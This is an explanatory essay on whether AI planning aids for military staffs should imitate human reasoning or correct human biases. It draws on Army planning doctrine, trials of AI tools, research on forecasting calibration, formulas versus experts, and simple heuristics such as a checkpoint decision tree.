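# Should AI planning aids for the military reason like humans or avoid human biases?

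## How military planning works and what a decision-support system adds

Military planning turns a mission into orders that units can carry out. A commander plans with a staff of specialists in intelligence, movement, artillery and supply, nearly always against a deadline and knowing little about what the enemy intends. Decision-support systems now do some of this work. They are software that informs or recommends a decision, which a person then makes. The newest can summarise intelligence, draft a plan, compare it with others and write it up as an order.

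People disagree about how such a system should reason. Some want designers to keep the known errors of human judgment out of it. Others think experienced officers' rules of thumb work well when information is scarce, and that software should use them. A third group cares more about whether a commander can follow the system's reasons than about how it reaches its answer. A fourth would rather have it do what a tired staff does badly, such as producing more options and finding flaws in the preferred one. Knowing what a staff does helps in judging between these views.

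### One small mission in seven steps

The US Army plans using a seven-step procedure called the military decision-making process. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, refers staffs to Field Manual 5-0 for the doctrine and reports that units do better at the Army's training centres when they have practised the procedure beforehand.

In an invented mission, a battalion must put one of its companies at a bridge by 06:00 tomorrow. The company has twelve working vehicles and 1,800 litres of fuel. It can take a paved road for 120 km at 40 km/h, with each vehicle using one litre per kilometre, or a dirt track for 80 km at 20 km/h, with each vehicle using two. Planners must work out whether the company can reach the bridge on time with the fuel it has.

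In step 1, receipt of the mission, the staff collects maps and orders and divides up the available time. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a staff guide from 2020, reserves at least two-thirds of that time for subordinate units. If the order arrives at 14:00 and the company must drive off at 02:00, the battalion staff has four hours and must issue its own order by 18:00. Software can already save time at this step. Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in which their brigade staff used an AI tool to pull tasks, constraints and deadlines out of the division's order. The brigade sent its battalions a first warning order within an hour.

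In step 2, mission analysis, the staff works out what the facts imply. The Army's guide uses fuel as an example. A brigade with 200,000 gallons can manoeuvre for only another 24 hours, so it should ask for 400,000 more and set a line it will not cross unless the fuel arrives. In the company's case, twelve vehicles need 1,440 litres for the road and 1,920 for the track. The track would take 120 litres more than the company has, so it can't use that route unless it finds more fuel.

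*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a trial of AI agents on this step by instructors and students at the Army's Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students working by hand took about five hours, while two students using the agents took two hours, including an hour of setup. The agents wrote clear problem and mission statements but could not draw maps, and they left out the risk assessment because nobody had told them to include one. The experimenters rated the AI briefing as 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that depended on graphics. The agents saved a lot of labour, but this was a single trial, scored by the people who ran it. Because they rated the AI briefing against the human one, the trial could not show whether either would have led to a good plan.

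In step 3, the staff develops courses of action, which are candidate plans for the mission that it will later compare. The Army requires each one to be feasible, acceptable, suitable, complete and distinguishable from the rest. The road plan is feasible, and the track plan is feasible only with the extra fuel. The planners at Fort Polk deliberately kept AI out of this step and built their courses of action by hand at the map, because they believed the choice of where to fight and what to risk belonged to the commander. Others are automating this step. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several courses of action for a staff to consider.

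In step 4 the staff analyses each course of action, usually with a war game that works through one side's action, the other side's reaction and the first side's counteraction. Suppose the company takes the road and the enemy blocks it, forcing a 30 km detour. The company now drives 150 km and reaches the bridge at 05:45. It arrives in time and holds the bridge, but has no fuel left to move. The staff plays the plan through to find problems like this, which the first calculation did not show.

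A language model can act as umpire in such a game. The staff college tested this too, and Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) reports the results. When the students described every friendly action in detail, the model's rulings kept favouring the friendly side and people had to intervene. A shorter prompt, with only the main effort and key tasks, produced rulings the staff found more realistic. In one turn, a battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies, and the model left the battalion at 75% of its strength and the enemy at 40%. The staff thought this far too optimistic. The model had counted air support and artillery at full effect, while the officers had assumed, without noticing, that both would do little. When both were set to weak, the battalion fell to 55%.

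The rerun showed that the model's output moved in a sensible direction when the inputs changed, and that the staff had been making a hidden assumption. No one knows what would have happened to the battalion. The experimenters took the rerun as proof that the model's logic was sound, but that conclusion is too strong.

In step 5, the staff compares the surviving plans on criteria such as speed, fuel and exposure to fire, and in step 6 the commander approves one. Software can fill in the comparison table and assign each plan a probability of success.

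Step 7 is the production of orders. At Fort Polk, a planner talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes, a tool transcribed it, and half an hour later an AI system had turned the transcript into a first draft of a brigade order in the correct format. Drafts from the staff's AI tools over the exercise also contained wrong unit names, control measures that did not exist, and time and distance calculations that were off by thirty to sixty minutes, all of which the officers caught. In the bridge mission, an error of that size would make the track plan fail, because its arrival time is exactly 06:00, and the road plan would fail too once the detour is included.

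### Three families of system

The oldest approach is to write the knowledge down. Developers of expert systems turn a specialist's judgment into rules, and an ontology, a structured data model, records what kinds of thing exist and how they relate. For example, it might record that a vehicle needs a driver and fuel, and that fuel use depends on distance and ground. Hawkins, Zaroukian and Raglin, in an essay for the Modern War Institute, illustrate the approach with a question much like the bridge mission. The program looks up the vehicles, does the multiplication and answers yes or no. It gives the same answer every time, and anyone can check the steps. But somebody has to enter everything that matters and keep it current. If nobody has recorded that the track flooded last night, the system will keep recommending the track without indicating any uncertainty.

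A simulation plays a plan forward inside a model of the battlefield, and a search program tries many variants and keeps the ones that score best. For the bridge, a program could simulate the road march a thousand times with random breakdowns and roadblocks. If the company arrives by 06:00 in 830 of those runs, the program reports an 83% chance. That figure is only as good as the assumed breakdown rates and enemy behavior. The Army's best-known simulation of this type, OneSAF, models individual soldiers, tanks and helicopters, but *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (2022) describes it as costly to set up and hard to use even for experienced soldiers. Commanders cannot see the whole battlefield, and the same article points out that search had its famous victories in games where both players see the whole board, such as chess and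 Go.

Language models, the newest family, learn from enormous amounts of text and produce an answer piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it. Nobody has to write rules about bridges, and the model can draft a plan from the brigade's order, a fuel report and a weather forecast, all in ordinary prose. However, the same question can produce different answers on different days, and a wrong answer can look as polished as a right one.

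People combine these tools. The staff college loaded its manuals and scenario documents into an ontology so that a language model could use them. A language model can also pass a fuel calculation to an ordinary program instead of guessing the answer.

All three families are better at predicting physical processes than what people will do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people. How much fuel twelve vehicles will burn over 120 km can be calculated from good data. Whether the enemy will block the road is harder to predict, because models of human behaviour are poor and there are few wars to learn from.

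### What is in use in late 2026

The most prominent system is Maven, made by the American company Palantir. It combines data from many military sources and lets users run AI models and applications on that data. Breaking Defense reported in *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) that American regional commands were already using Maven heavily to share and analyse planning data when NATO chose it. The Pentagon's AI chief said that by September 2026 it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older American data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

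NATO's version of the Maven Smart System reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026 (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*, 2026). Some writers give the date as August because the centre published its account that month. The system runs models from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta, and it is cleared for NATO's classified network. Developers built more than fifty applications for it during 2025 (Rozouvan, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, 2026). About 550 people have used it at the Joint Warfare Centre (Military Strategy Magazine, *Strategy and AI, Part I*, 2026).

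Everyone in Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's operations, now has access. Colonel Arnel David, who leads the rollout, told Forces News in *Melting the frozen middle* that the generals and admirals are convinced, and that the resistance comes from officers of his own rank who prefer to keep using PowerPoint.

"Full technical operational capability" means that the software met the headquarters' requirements. It does not show that the plans got better, a question the US Air Force has begun to test in experiments.

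### What "reasoning like a human" can mean

People who argue over whether planning software should reason like a human are often arguing about different things.

Reasoning like a human could mean following the same process as a person, but the process in the Army's manuals often differs from what planners do. The manuals describe a staff that develops several distinct options and compares them. The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998) reviewed earlier studies of Army planning and found that many staffs produced only one option. Where they produced three, researchers heard them called "the 'best', the 'look-alike', and the 'throw-away.'" Experienced planners tended to explore one idea in depth to see whether it would work, and turned to another only if it failed. The psychologist Gary Klein calls this recognition-primed decision, in which an expert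 recognises a familiar pattern, takes the first workable option and tests it in imagination. A program that scores five courses of action is therefore imitating the manuals rather than experienced planners.

A second meaning is that the software makes the same errors as people, which can happen even if it works differently from the way people think. For example, if officers' written estimates of march times are too short, a model trained on those estimates may also underestimate march times.

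The third meaning is that the software gives reasons a person can follow. Hawkins and colleagues describe an officer at an Army workshop who worried about having to recommend a machine's course of action to a commander without being able to say why. A search program that tries a million routes, as no human would, could still address that worry by ending with a line such as "take the road: arrival 05:00, 360 litres left." A language model, by contrast, can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

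So it is perfectly consistent to want software that works nothing like a human, avoids human errors and still explains itself in human terms.

### Rules of thumb, errors and stated confidence

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that uses little information and ignores the rest. A well-known one among Army planners is to bring three times the defender's strength to a deliberate attack. The Army's staff guide bases the matching rule for defence on history, in which defenders have had slightly better than even odds against attackers about three times as strong. The ratio compares only strength and leaves out the ground, morale and training, so the guide offers it as a starting point.

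A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgment from a stated standard, such as logic, probability or accuracy. Suppose the battalion staff favors the road within the first ten minutes and then reads every later report as a reason to use it. The Army warns its war-gamers against this habit of reaching a conclusion early and gathering facts to fit it. A heuristic can produce a bias when the information it ignores matters, but it is not itself a bias.

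Noise is unwanted scatter between judgments of the same case. If five officers estimate how long the march will take, they might answer 2.5, 3, 3.25, 4 and 4.75 hours. If the true figure is 3.5 hours, their average is right and so shows no bias, but the plan still depends heavily on which officer was on duty. If all five had said 2.75 hours, their estimates would have been biased but not noisy.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An officer who copies the arrival time from a neatly formatted AI draft without measuring the route shows this bias.

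Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the plans given a 70% chance of success will succeed. Overconfidence means that average stated confidence is higher than the share of judgments that prove right. If a system gives each of ten plans a 90% chance of success and six succeed, it was overconfident by 30 percentage points.

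The Brier score summarizes such a record in one number. It is the average, over all the plans, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. At 90%, each of the six successes leaves a gap of 0.1, which squares to 0.01, and each of the four failures leaves a gap of 0.9, which squares to 0.81. The squares add up to 3.30, and dividing by the ten plans gives a score of 0.33.

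The confident forecasts did worse than a system that gave every plan a 50% chance of success, which would have scored 0.25. Giving every plan 60% would have scored 0.24, the best possible result with the same number for all ten plans. Those forecasts would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between the plans. To help with that choice, a system has to distinguish plans that are likely to succeed from those that are likely to fail. Giving 80% to the six that succeeded and 30% to the four that failed would have scored 0.06.

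## The case for designing out human biases

Software that corrects planners' judgments of odds is useful mainly if they judge odds poorly. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, reports that most of the officers and officials he surveyed would have scored better by answering "50%" to every question. This is the best evidence for making planning software more precise than its users.

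### What officials know and how sure they are

Between 2015 and 2023 Friedman surveyed 1,894 people at four colleges for senior officers and officials: the US National War College, the Canadian Forces College, the NATO Defense College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Nearly three-quarters were serving in the military, and the rest were civilians from institutions such as foreign ministries and intelligence agencies. Each person read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true, which produced 63,130 judgments. Most statements concerned the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A few concerned the future, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

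When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time. When they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

They could tell likelier statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence hurt their scores more than this ability helped. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better by being less certain every time. Judgments of 90% that come true 58% of the time have an average Brier score of 0.346. If a crude program relabels each of them as 58%, the score improves to 0.244. The program needs no information about defence budgets or Ukraine, only a record of how often these people's 90% judgments have come true before.

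Friedman also found a bias towards false positives, meaning that people too readily believed the statements he showed them. In some groups, he asked half the people for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and the other half for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but over 280 such questions they came to 110%. A battalion staff with this bias would overestimate both the chance that the enemy will block a road and the chance that the road will stay open. Software can collect both estimates and reject a total above 100%. The estimates may still be wrong, but they will no longer depend on how the question is worded.

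Training is a quick alternative to software. Friedman gave a random subset of participants a short explanation, which took about two minutes to read, of how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for those who had not seen it, which closes about two-fifths of the gap to 0.250. Nearly all of the gain came from people becoming more cautious, so they were doing in their heads roughly what the relabelling program does. Training is worth trying for a staff with no software. But the trained group still did worse than 0.250, and Friedman tested them minutes after they read the explanation, so he could not tell whether the effect would last until an officer's next planning session or hold up when the officer is tired.

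The more serious doubt is whether survey answers are good evidence about plans. None of Friedman's questions was about an operation the respondent was planning, and respondents answered without a staff, a map or hours to think. Friedman acknowledges that he measured intuition, but he argues that first impressions shape later analysis and that officers under time pressure have little else to go on. His participants were, if anything, more overconfident about the future than about the present, although he could not make the two sets of questions equally hard.

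Careful analysts can also be underconfident. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes that found underconfidence in 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. A program that made every forecast less confident would have made these worse. The correction therefore has to be based on how accurate its users' past forecasts were, and most staffs keep no record of that.

### How the errors get into a plan

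The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take. LSE's *Book Review* (2022), on a book about errors of judgment, attributes it to people overestimating their own capacities. In the bridge mission, the company that takes the detour arrives fifteen minutes early if it averages 40 km/h, but ten minutes late if it averages 36 km/h. A staff concentrating on this route and these drivers can easily miss a shortfall in speed of that size because it isn't considering how the last twenty night marches went.

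*Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009) gives a civilian example of the same optimism. People who had started small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80% or more, but about a third of small businesses succeed. A planning aid could simply print the speeds of past marches next to the staff's estimate, where they would be hard to ignore.

Anchoring is the tendency to adjust too little from the first number mentioned. Suppose an intelligence officer guesses that ten enemy soldiers hold a crossroads, and later reports point to thirty. The staff might raise its estimate only to eighteen. Software can calculate an estimate from the reports alone. That estimate will also act as an anchor if officers see it before making their own, so they should write theirs down first.

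The Army warns its war-gamers against gathering facts to fit an early conclusion, a habit usually called confirmation bias. Friedman's example is the American assessment in 2002 that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. There was also evidence that the tubes were for conventional rockets, and this explanation proved correct. He thinks that organising the work around one question, whether Iraq was building nuclear weapons, probably made the error worse. A planning aid could require a probability for each explanation (centrifuges, rockets, something else), so that someone would at least have to consider the rockets.

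### Whether the errors favour fighting

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, and Jonathan Renshon, a political scientist, argue that human errors in a conflict are mostly hawkish, meaning that they incline people to suspicion, hostility and aggression and make them slow to trust or cooperate. Because these errors mostly point the same way, they cancel out less than random errors would. Kahneman and Renshon claim that a leader who hears a hawk and a dove will find the hawk more persuasive than the arguments justify.

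Optimism is the simplest of the seven biases. Wars usually start when both sides expect to win, so their estimated chances of victory add up to more than 100%, much like the answers to Friedman's paired questions. In a war game that Kahneman and Renshon describe, players were generally too optimistic about how they would do. Those who launched unprovoked attacks were especially likely to be overconfident, although the effect was statistically significant only for men.

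People also blame an opponent's hostile acts on its character and overlook the pressures it is under, while assuming that their own good intentions are obvious. During the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson thought China could not possibly see the American advance towards its border as a threat, but China sent in almost 800,000 troops.

People also take risks to avoid a certain loss. Most would choose a 90% chance of losing $1,000 over losing $900 for certain, although the expected loss is the same. A commander whose attack is failing faces this type of choice and is tempted to commit the reserve. In negotiations, each side feels the loss of a tenth of its own arsenal more than it values an equal cut by the enemy, and it thinks less of a proposal because the enemy made it. The remaining bias, pseudo-certainty, is planning for a war as though it were certain to happen. Kahneman and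 Renshon think Israeli hawks did this when they opposed returning the Sinai to Egypt. The territory would certainly help in a war, but returning it also made war less likely.

Group discussion does not seem to reduce these biases. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on several of them, in which groups were just as susceptible as individuals, whether or not the group had a leader. Diverse groups did no better. Knowing about a bias is not much protection either. Kahneman and Renshon cite students who kept blaming people's character over their circumstances after learning that this was an error.

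Still, this is the weakest part of the case. Kahneman and Renshon say they noticed the pattern by chance while listing biases and have found no deep reason for it. Another list might show it less strongly. Most of the experiments behind it had nothing to do with war, and a suspicious leader is sometimes right, as they concede about Europe in the 1930s. Most of the seven biases also concern whether to fight or settle, which a battalion staff does not decide. Only optimism and gambling to avoid a loss clearly apply to its work, and a designer could reasonably start with those.

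### Formulas against experts

So far this shows only that people make mistakes, and a machine could make worse ones. Evidence that simple calculation does better goes back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies comparing two ways of making predictions from the same facts: the clinical method, in which an expert considers the facts and forms a view, and the mechanical method, in which someone enters them into a formula.

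*Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures*, by Grove and Meehl, later reviewed 136 studies comparing formulas with experts and found that the formula almost always equalled or beat the expert. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas had a modest advantage, with about 10% greater accuracy on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The remaining studies found little difference.

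The formula does not even have to be a good one. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, studied linear models, which multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

A proper linear model uses the weights that best fit past cases. An improper one has weights chosen some other way, such as setting them all equal. Before adding up the facts, the user has to score them on a common scale where higher is better.

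Dawes's own example was admission to graduate study in psychology at the University of Oregon. He measured success by correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with how professors later rated the students. The correlation was 0.38 for a formula with fitted weights for test score, grades and the selectivity of the student's earlier college, and 0.48 when the weights were equal. He had usable committee ratings for only 23 of the 111 students, so the 0.19 is uncertain, but the same pattern appeared elsewhere. When students at Illinois predicted other students' grades, their average correlation was 0.33, compared with 0.60 for equal weights.

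Equal weights can beat fitted ones because fitting picks up chance patterns in a small sample. Dawes estimates that a fitted formula needs 15 or 20 past cases for every fact it uses before it outperforms equal weights. The exact weights also matter less than one would expect. If X and Y are unrelated facts, and one planner scores plans by X + 2Y while another uses 2X + Y, their scores correlate at 0.80 even though the planners disagree about which fact is more important.

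Experts are still needed. Dawes argues that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In a study he cites, specialists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and then rated the overall severity. A formula using the features they had recorded predicted how long the patients lived, but their overall ratings did not.

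Dawes also describes a case that closely resembles a staff comparing courses of action. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted a new bullet, civil liberties groups objected, and both sides argued about particular bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and they answered that it should stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and spare bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those three goals, which the researchers weighted equally. The top-scoring bullet stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to injure people, and the city adopted it. All but eight of the bullets were plainly inferior to some other bullet, and any set of weights would have picked one of those eight. Much of the benefit therefore came from considering what people wanted separately from what each bullet did.

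A planning aid could work the same way in step 5 of the Army's procedure. The commander would choose the criteria, the specialists would rate each plan on those criteria without knowing the totals, and the software would add up the ratings.

### Removing the scatter

Much of a formula's advantage comes from doing the same thing every time, as Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue in their book *Noise*. In an extract, Marketplace's *When noise influences decision making* (2021), they complain that bias gets all the attention when noise is sometimes the bigger problem. Two of the three tested an insurance company, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. Executives in various industries had guessed that experts' judgments would differ by about 10%, but the median difference between the company's underwriters, pricing identical policies, was 55%.

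The average squared error of a set of estimates equals the square of their bias plus their noise, measured as variance (the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean). The five officers whose estimates of a 3.5-hour march were scattered but right on average had an average squared error of 0.63. The five who all said 2.75 hours had one of 0.56, so the two groups were about equally wrong. Averaging each group's estimates eliminates the first group's error but leaves the second group's unchanged. Kahneman said in an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019) that averaging the estimates of twelve underwriters likewise removes the noise but not the bias.

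In *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, Yu and Kuncel (2020) tested how much consistency alone improves predictions. They used three samples totaling 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and judgment, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel replaced the overall rating with a formula that applied the same seven random, positive weights to every candidate. They repeated this 10,000 times for each sample. The random formulas predicted later job performance better than the psychologists in 77% of the runs in one sample and in every run in the other two. When they drew new weights for each candidate, the advantage disappeared. In one sample, the psychologists did about as well as the changing weights, with a correlation with job performance of 0.16 for both.

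For a planning staff, this supports using a fixed calculation rather than asking a language model for an overall verdict, since the model may give a different one the next day. Consistency also has a drawback that would not show up in a single company's hiring records. If officers misjudge march times in different directions, some brigades will still get them right, but a shared program that underestimates march times will make every brigade late.

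### What a formula needs from the world

Dawes dismissed the claim that better experts or different outcomes would reverse his results. He wrote that its proponents had had 25 years to produce an example and had not done so. War is a harder case under the conditions Dawes himself set.

His models work when more of a good thing is better regardless of the other facts. That is often untrue of plans. More vehicles would normally improve a plan, but with sixteen instead of twelve the company would run out of fuel on the road to the bridge. A formula that simply added points for vehicles would give the failing plan a higher score. Designers can avoid this particular problem by checking feasibility before scoring, as the Army already tells staffs to do, but they have to know about the interaction first.

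Formulas can also miss rare facts that override everything else, which Meehl called "broken-leg" cues. A formula that predicts a man's weekly trip to the cinema well will still be wrong in the week he breaks his leg. Yu and Kuncel accept that experts can spot such cues, but argue that they are rare and that people see them too often, so the formula is still more accurate over the long run. Their argument is reasonable for hiring managers but weaker for soldiers, because an enemy has every reason to make the unusual happen and can use a predictable preference for the fast road to decide where to place an ambush.

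Formulas also need data on outcomes, if only to check that each fact is counted in the right direction. Armies can collect plenty of data on march speeds, fuel use, breakdowns and the time it takes to issue an order, because these recur in training. For those, there is a strong case for letting a calculation overrule a confident officer, and the main obstacle is keeping the records. The case is weaker for predicting whether a particular enemy will defend a particular bridge, not least because the enemy may change its habits once it works out what the software predicts. An aid can still make a staff consider the alternatives and keep its probabilities consistent, but there is no good evidence that a formula would answer that question better than the intelligence officer.

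## The case for human-like heuristics

Some psychologists think rules of thumb are most useful when there is little data to put into a formula, as when a military staff must predict what an enemy will do. They argue that these rules, which are widely agreed to save time, can also be more accurate than methods that use all the available information.

### Good enough, and good for what

In the 1950s Herbert Simon, who worked on both economics and early AI, argued that people mostly decide what would be good enough, consider options one at a time and take the first that meets that standard, rather than looking for the best one. He called this satisficing. In the bridge mission, the commander might want the company to arrive by 05:30 with at least 200 litres of fuel left. The road plan gets it there at 05:00 with 360 litres, so the staff would stop looking for other plans and start writing the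 order. This would give the drivers and platoon leaders more time to prepare.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, point out that Simon saw satisficing as a response to the difficulty of some problems as well as to the limits of human brains. Chess has a best sequence of moves, but no person or computer can find it because there are too many sequences to check. Planning a battle is even harder because nobody can list all the possible moves.

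Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, adds that how good a heuristic is depends on the environment, an idea he calls ecological rationality. "Take the road the last convoy took" is a good rule where floods are the main danger, because the last convoy has just tested the road, but a bad one where an enemy is watching which roads convoys use.

Gigerenzer's *Psychological AI* (2023) gives a civilian example of a simple rule that worked despite changing conditions. Google's engineers analysed 50 million search terms to predict how many people would visit a doctor with flu. Their program was trained on data from 2003 to 2007, when flu came in winter. Swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, and the forecasts stayed too low for months. The engineers raised the number of variables from 45 to about 160, but the program then overestimated flu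 in 100 out of 108 weeks. Gigerenzer and three colleagues later tested a one-variable rule that predicts this week's figure will equal last week's. Its average error between 2007 and 2015 was 9%, compared with 20% for Google's program.

The rule is most useful for short-range forecasts. In another team's tests, no model beat it one or two weeks ahead, but a neural network did better at three or four weeks. A planner who assumes that the enemy's guns are still where they fired an hour ago is using much the same rule, and should not use it to predict where the guns will be next week.

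### Why ignoring information can reduce error

The split of squared error into bias and variance, which the last section applied to officers' estimates, also works for prediction methods, with one more term:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

Suppose a program learns from records of earlier departures to predict how many minutes late a company will set off. If it had learned from a different batch of records, it would have made a somewhat different prediction. Bias is the gap between the average of all those possible predictions and the correct value, and variance is how much the predictions scatter. Irreducible noise is chance variation in the departures themselves, which no program can predict. Kahneman uses "noise" differently, to mean the scatter between officers' judgments.

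One program uses a simple rule, such as predicting the same delay for every company, and has a bias of 3 and a variance of 4. The other is a flexible model that uses the weather, the hour and the state of the vehicles, and has a bias of 1 and a variance of 16. Irreducible noise adds the same amount to every score, so we can leave it out.

| Records available | Simple rule | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
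| Few | 3² + 4 = 13 | 1² + 16 = 17 |
| Four times as many | 3² + 1 = 10 | 1² + 4 = 5 |

With few records, the simple rule has the lower error, just as Dawes's equal weights could predict better than fitted ones. Four times the data cuts both variances to a quarter but does not change the biases, so the flexible model then has a much lower error. The two errors would be equal at one and a half times the original data. A designer who chose the simple rule last year may therefore need to test it again after one busy training season.

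Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves to samples of 30 days. Allowing more bends in a curve made it fit the sampled days more closely, but a fairly simple curve was best at predicting the other days.

Bias in this formula is a statistical property of a method, not the cognitive bias discussed in the last section. The formula shows that accepting some statistical bias can be worthwhile if it reduces variance by more. It doesn't support optimism, because if a staff's march estimates are right on average, taking fifteen minutes off each one adds bias without reducing variance.

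Real data support a modest version of the argument. A heuristic called take-the-best compares two options on the most reliable clue first. If they differ on that clue, it picks the option the clue favors and ignores everything else. To guess which of two cities is larger, for example, it might pick the one with a football team in the top league if the other has none. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that over 20 studies it predicted better than multiple regression, a standard way of weighting many facts, while using an average of 2.4 clues instead of 7.7. Keller and Katsikopoulos, in *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research* (2016), report a tie in the same 20 studies, at 76% accuracy. They also cite a later comparison on 51 datasets, in which regression scored 79% and the best rule of this type 78%. On 30 classification problems, simple trees trailed the best standard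 method by four percentage points with plenty of data to learn from, and by one point with little.

Simple rules usually perform nearly as well as more complex methods, and the gap is smallest when data are scarce. This is a good reason to use a simple rule when an officer has to apply it without a computer, but a weaker reason to build one into software, which can run the complex method just as easily.

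Newer models have also weakened the argument that small datasets call for simple rules. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), from the company Prior Labs, introduces a model trained in advance on many other datasets, so it starts with built-in assumptions about which patterns are likely. With both models on default settings, it beat XGBoost, a popular flexible method, on every small and medium-sized classification dataset tested. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compares a later version with CatBoost, a similar method, at predicting which borrowers will default. The newer model won on 13 of 14 datasets, and its relative advantage tended to be larger when there was less data. Training in advance reduces variance, much as a rigid rule does, but the resulting model is not human-like. These wins were over other flexible methods, so they do not show that the new models beat simple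 rules.

Simple rules may still have an advantage when conditions change. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine of these models on people unlike those in their training data. In one test, models trained on voter turnout in the rest of the United States had to predict turnout in the South. Accuracy generally fell, by up to 0.06 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Loza and colleagues did not test simple rules on the same data, so we don't know whether those would have lost less accuracy.

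### A three-question tree for a checkpoint

Keller and Katsikopoulos worked on a military problem where the most important data were almost entirely missing. A soldier at a checkpoint in Afghanistan sees a car approaching and must decide whether the driver is a suicide bomber. NATO gave soldiers a series of escalating responses (shout, show a weapon, fire a warning shot, fire at the grille or tyres, destroy the vehicle) but did not tell them when to move from one to the next.

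The researchers studied 1,060 leaked reports of vehicles approaching NATO forces between 2004 and 2009. In 1,053 cases the people in the vehicle were harmless, and these incidents left 204 civilians injured or dead. The other seven were successful suicide attacks. Soldiers had relied on a single cue: whether the vehicle slowed, stopped or moved aside when they signalled. They always stopped escalating if it did, and nearly always escalated further if it did not.

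An ordinary statistical program could do little with these reports. Trained only on the 1,053 harmless vehicles, it would classify every vehicle as harmless. Adding the seven attack reports would make it classify every lone driver as a bomber, because the only usable detail in those reports was that the attacker was alone.

Keller and Katsikopoulos instead built a fast-and-frugal tree, a short list of yes-or-no questions in which each question can settle the decision. They based it on military writing and interviews with German instructors and soldiers who had seen combat, and they finished it before they obtained the reports.

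1. Is there more than one person in the vehicle? If so, treat it as civilian. Suicide attackers are valuable to the people who send them, and putting two in one car would waste one.
2. If the driver is alone, does the vehicle obey signals? If it does not, treat it as hostile.
3. If a lone driver obeys, is there another sign of danger, such as a match with an intelligence report about a car bomb? If so, treat the vehicle as hostile. Otherwise, treat it as civilian.

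The number of people comes first because the experts considered it the strongest cue. The tree uses it only to rule vehicles out as threats, because most lone drivers are harmless too. The third question guards against a bomber who obeys signals to get close. When the researchers applied the tree to the 1,053 harmless vehicles, the first question alone settled 84% of cases.

| Type of vehicle | Number | Tree's answer | Civilians injured or killed |
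|---|---|---|---|
| Several people | 890 | Civilian | 183 |
| Lone driver, disobeys | 74 | Hostile | 10 |
| Lone driver, obeys | 85 | Civilian | 8 |
| Lone driver, obeys, other danger sign | 4 | Hostile | 3 |

The tree would have misclassified 78 people as hostile. Keller and Katsikopoulos compare this with the 204 actual casualties and conclude that the tree would have reduced casualties by more than 60%. Their estimate counts everyone the tree classifies as hostile as a casualty, which is too pessimistic, since only 13 people were hurt in the real incidents with those vehicles. It also assumes that nobody in the other 975 vehicles would have been hurt, which is too optimistic. When soldiers went no further than a warning shot, there were 33 civilian casualties in 733 incidents. At that rate, warning shots at all 975 vehicles would hurt about 44 people. Adding them to the 78 gives about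 122 casualties, roughly 40% fewer than 204.

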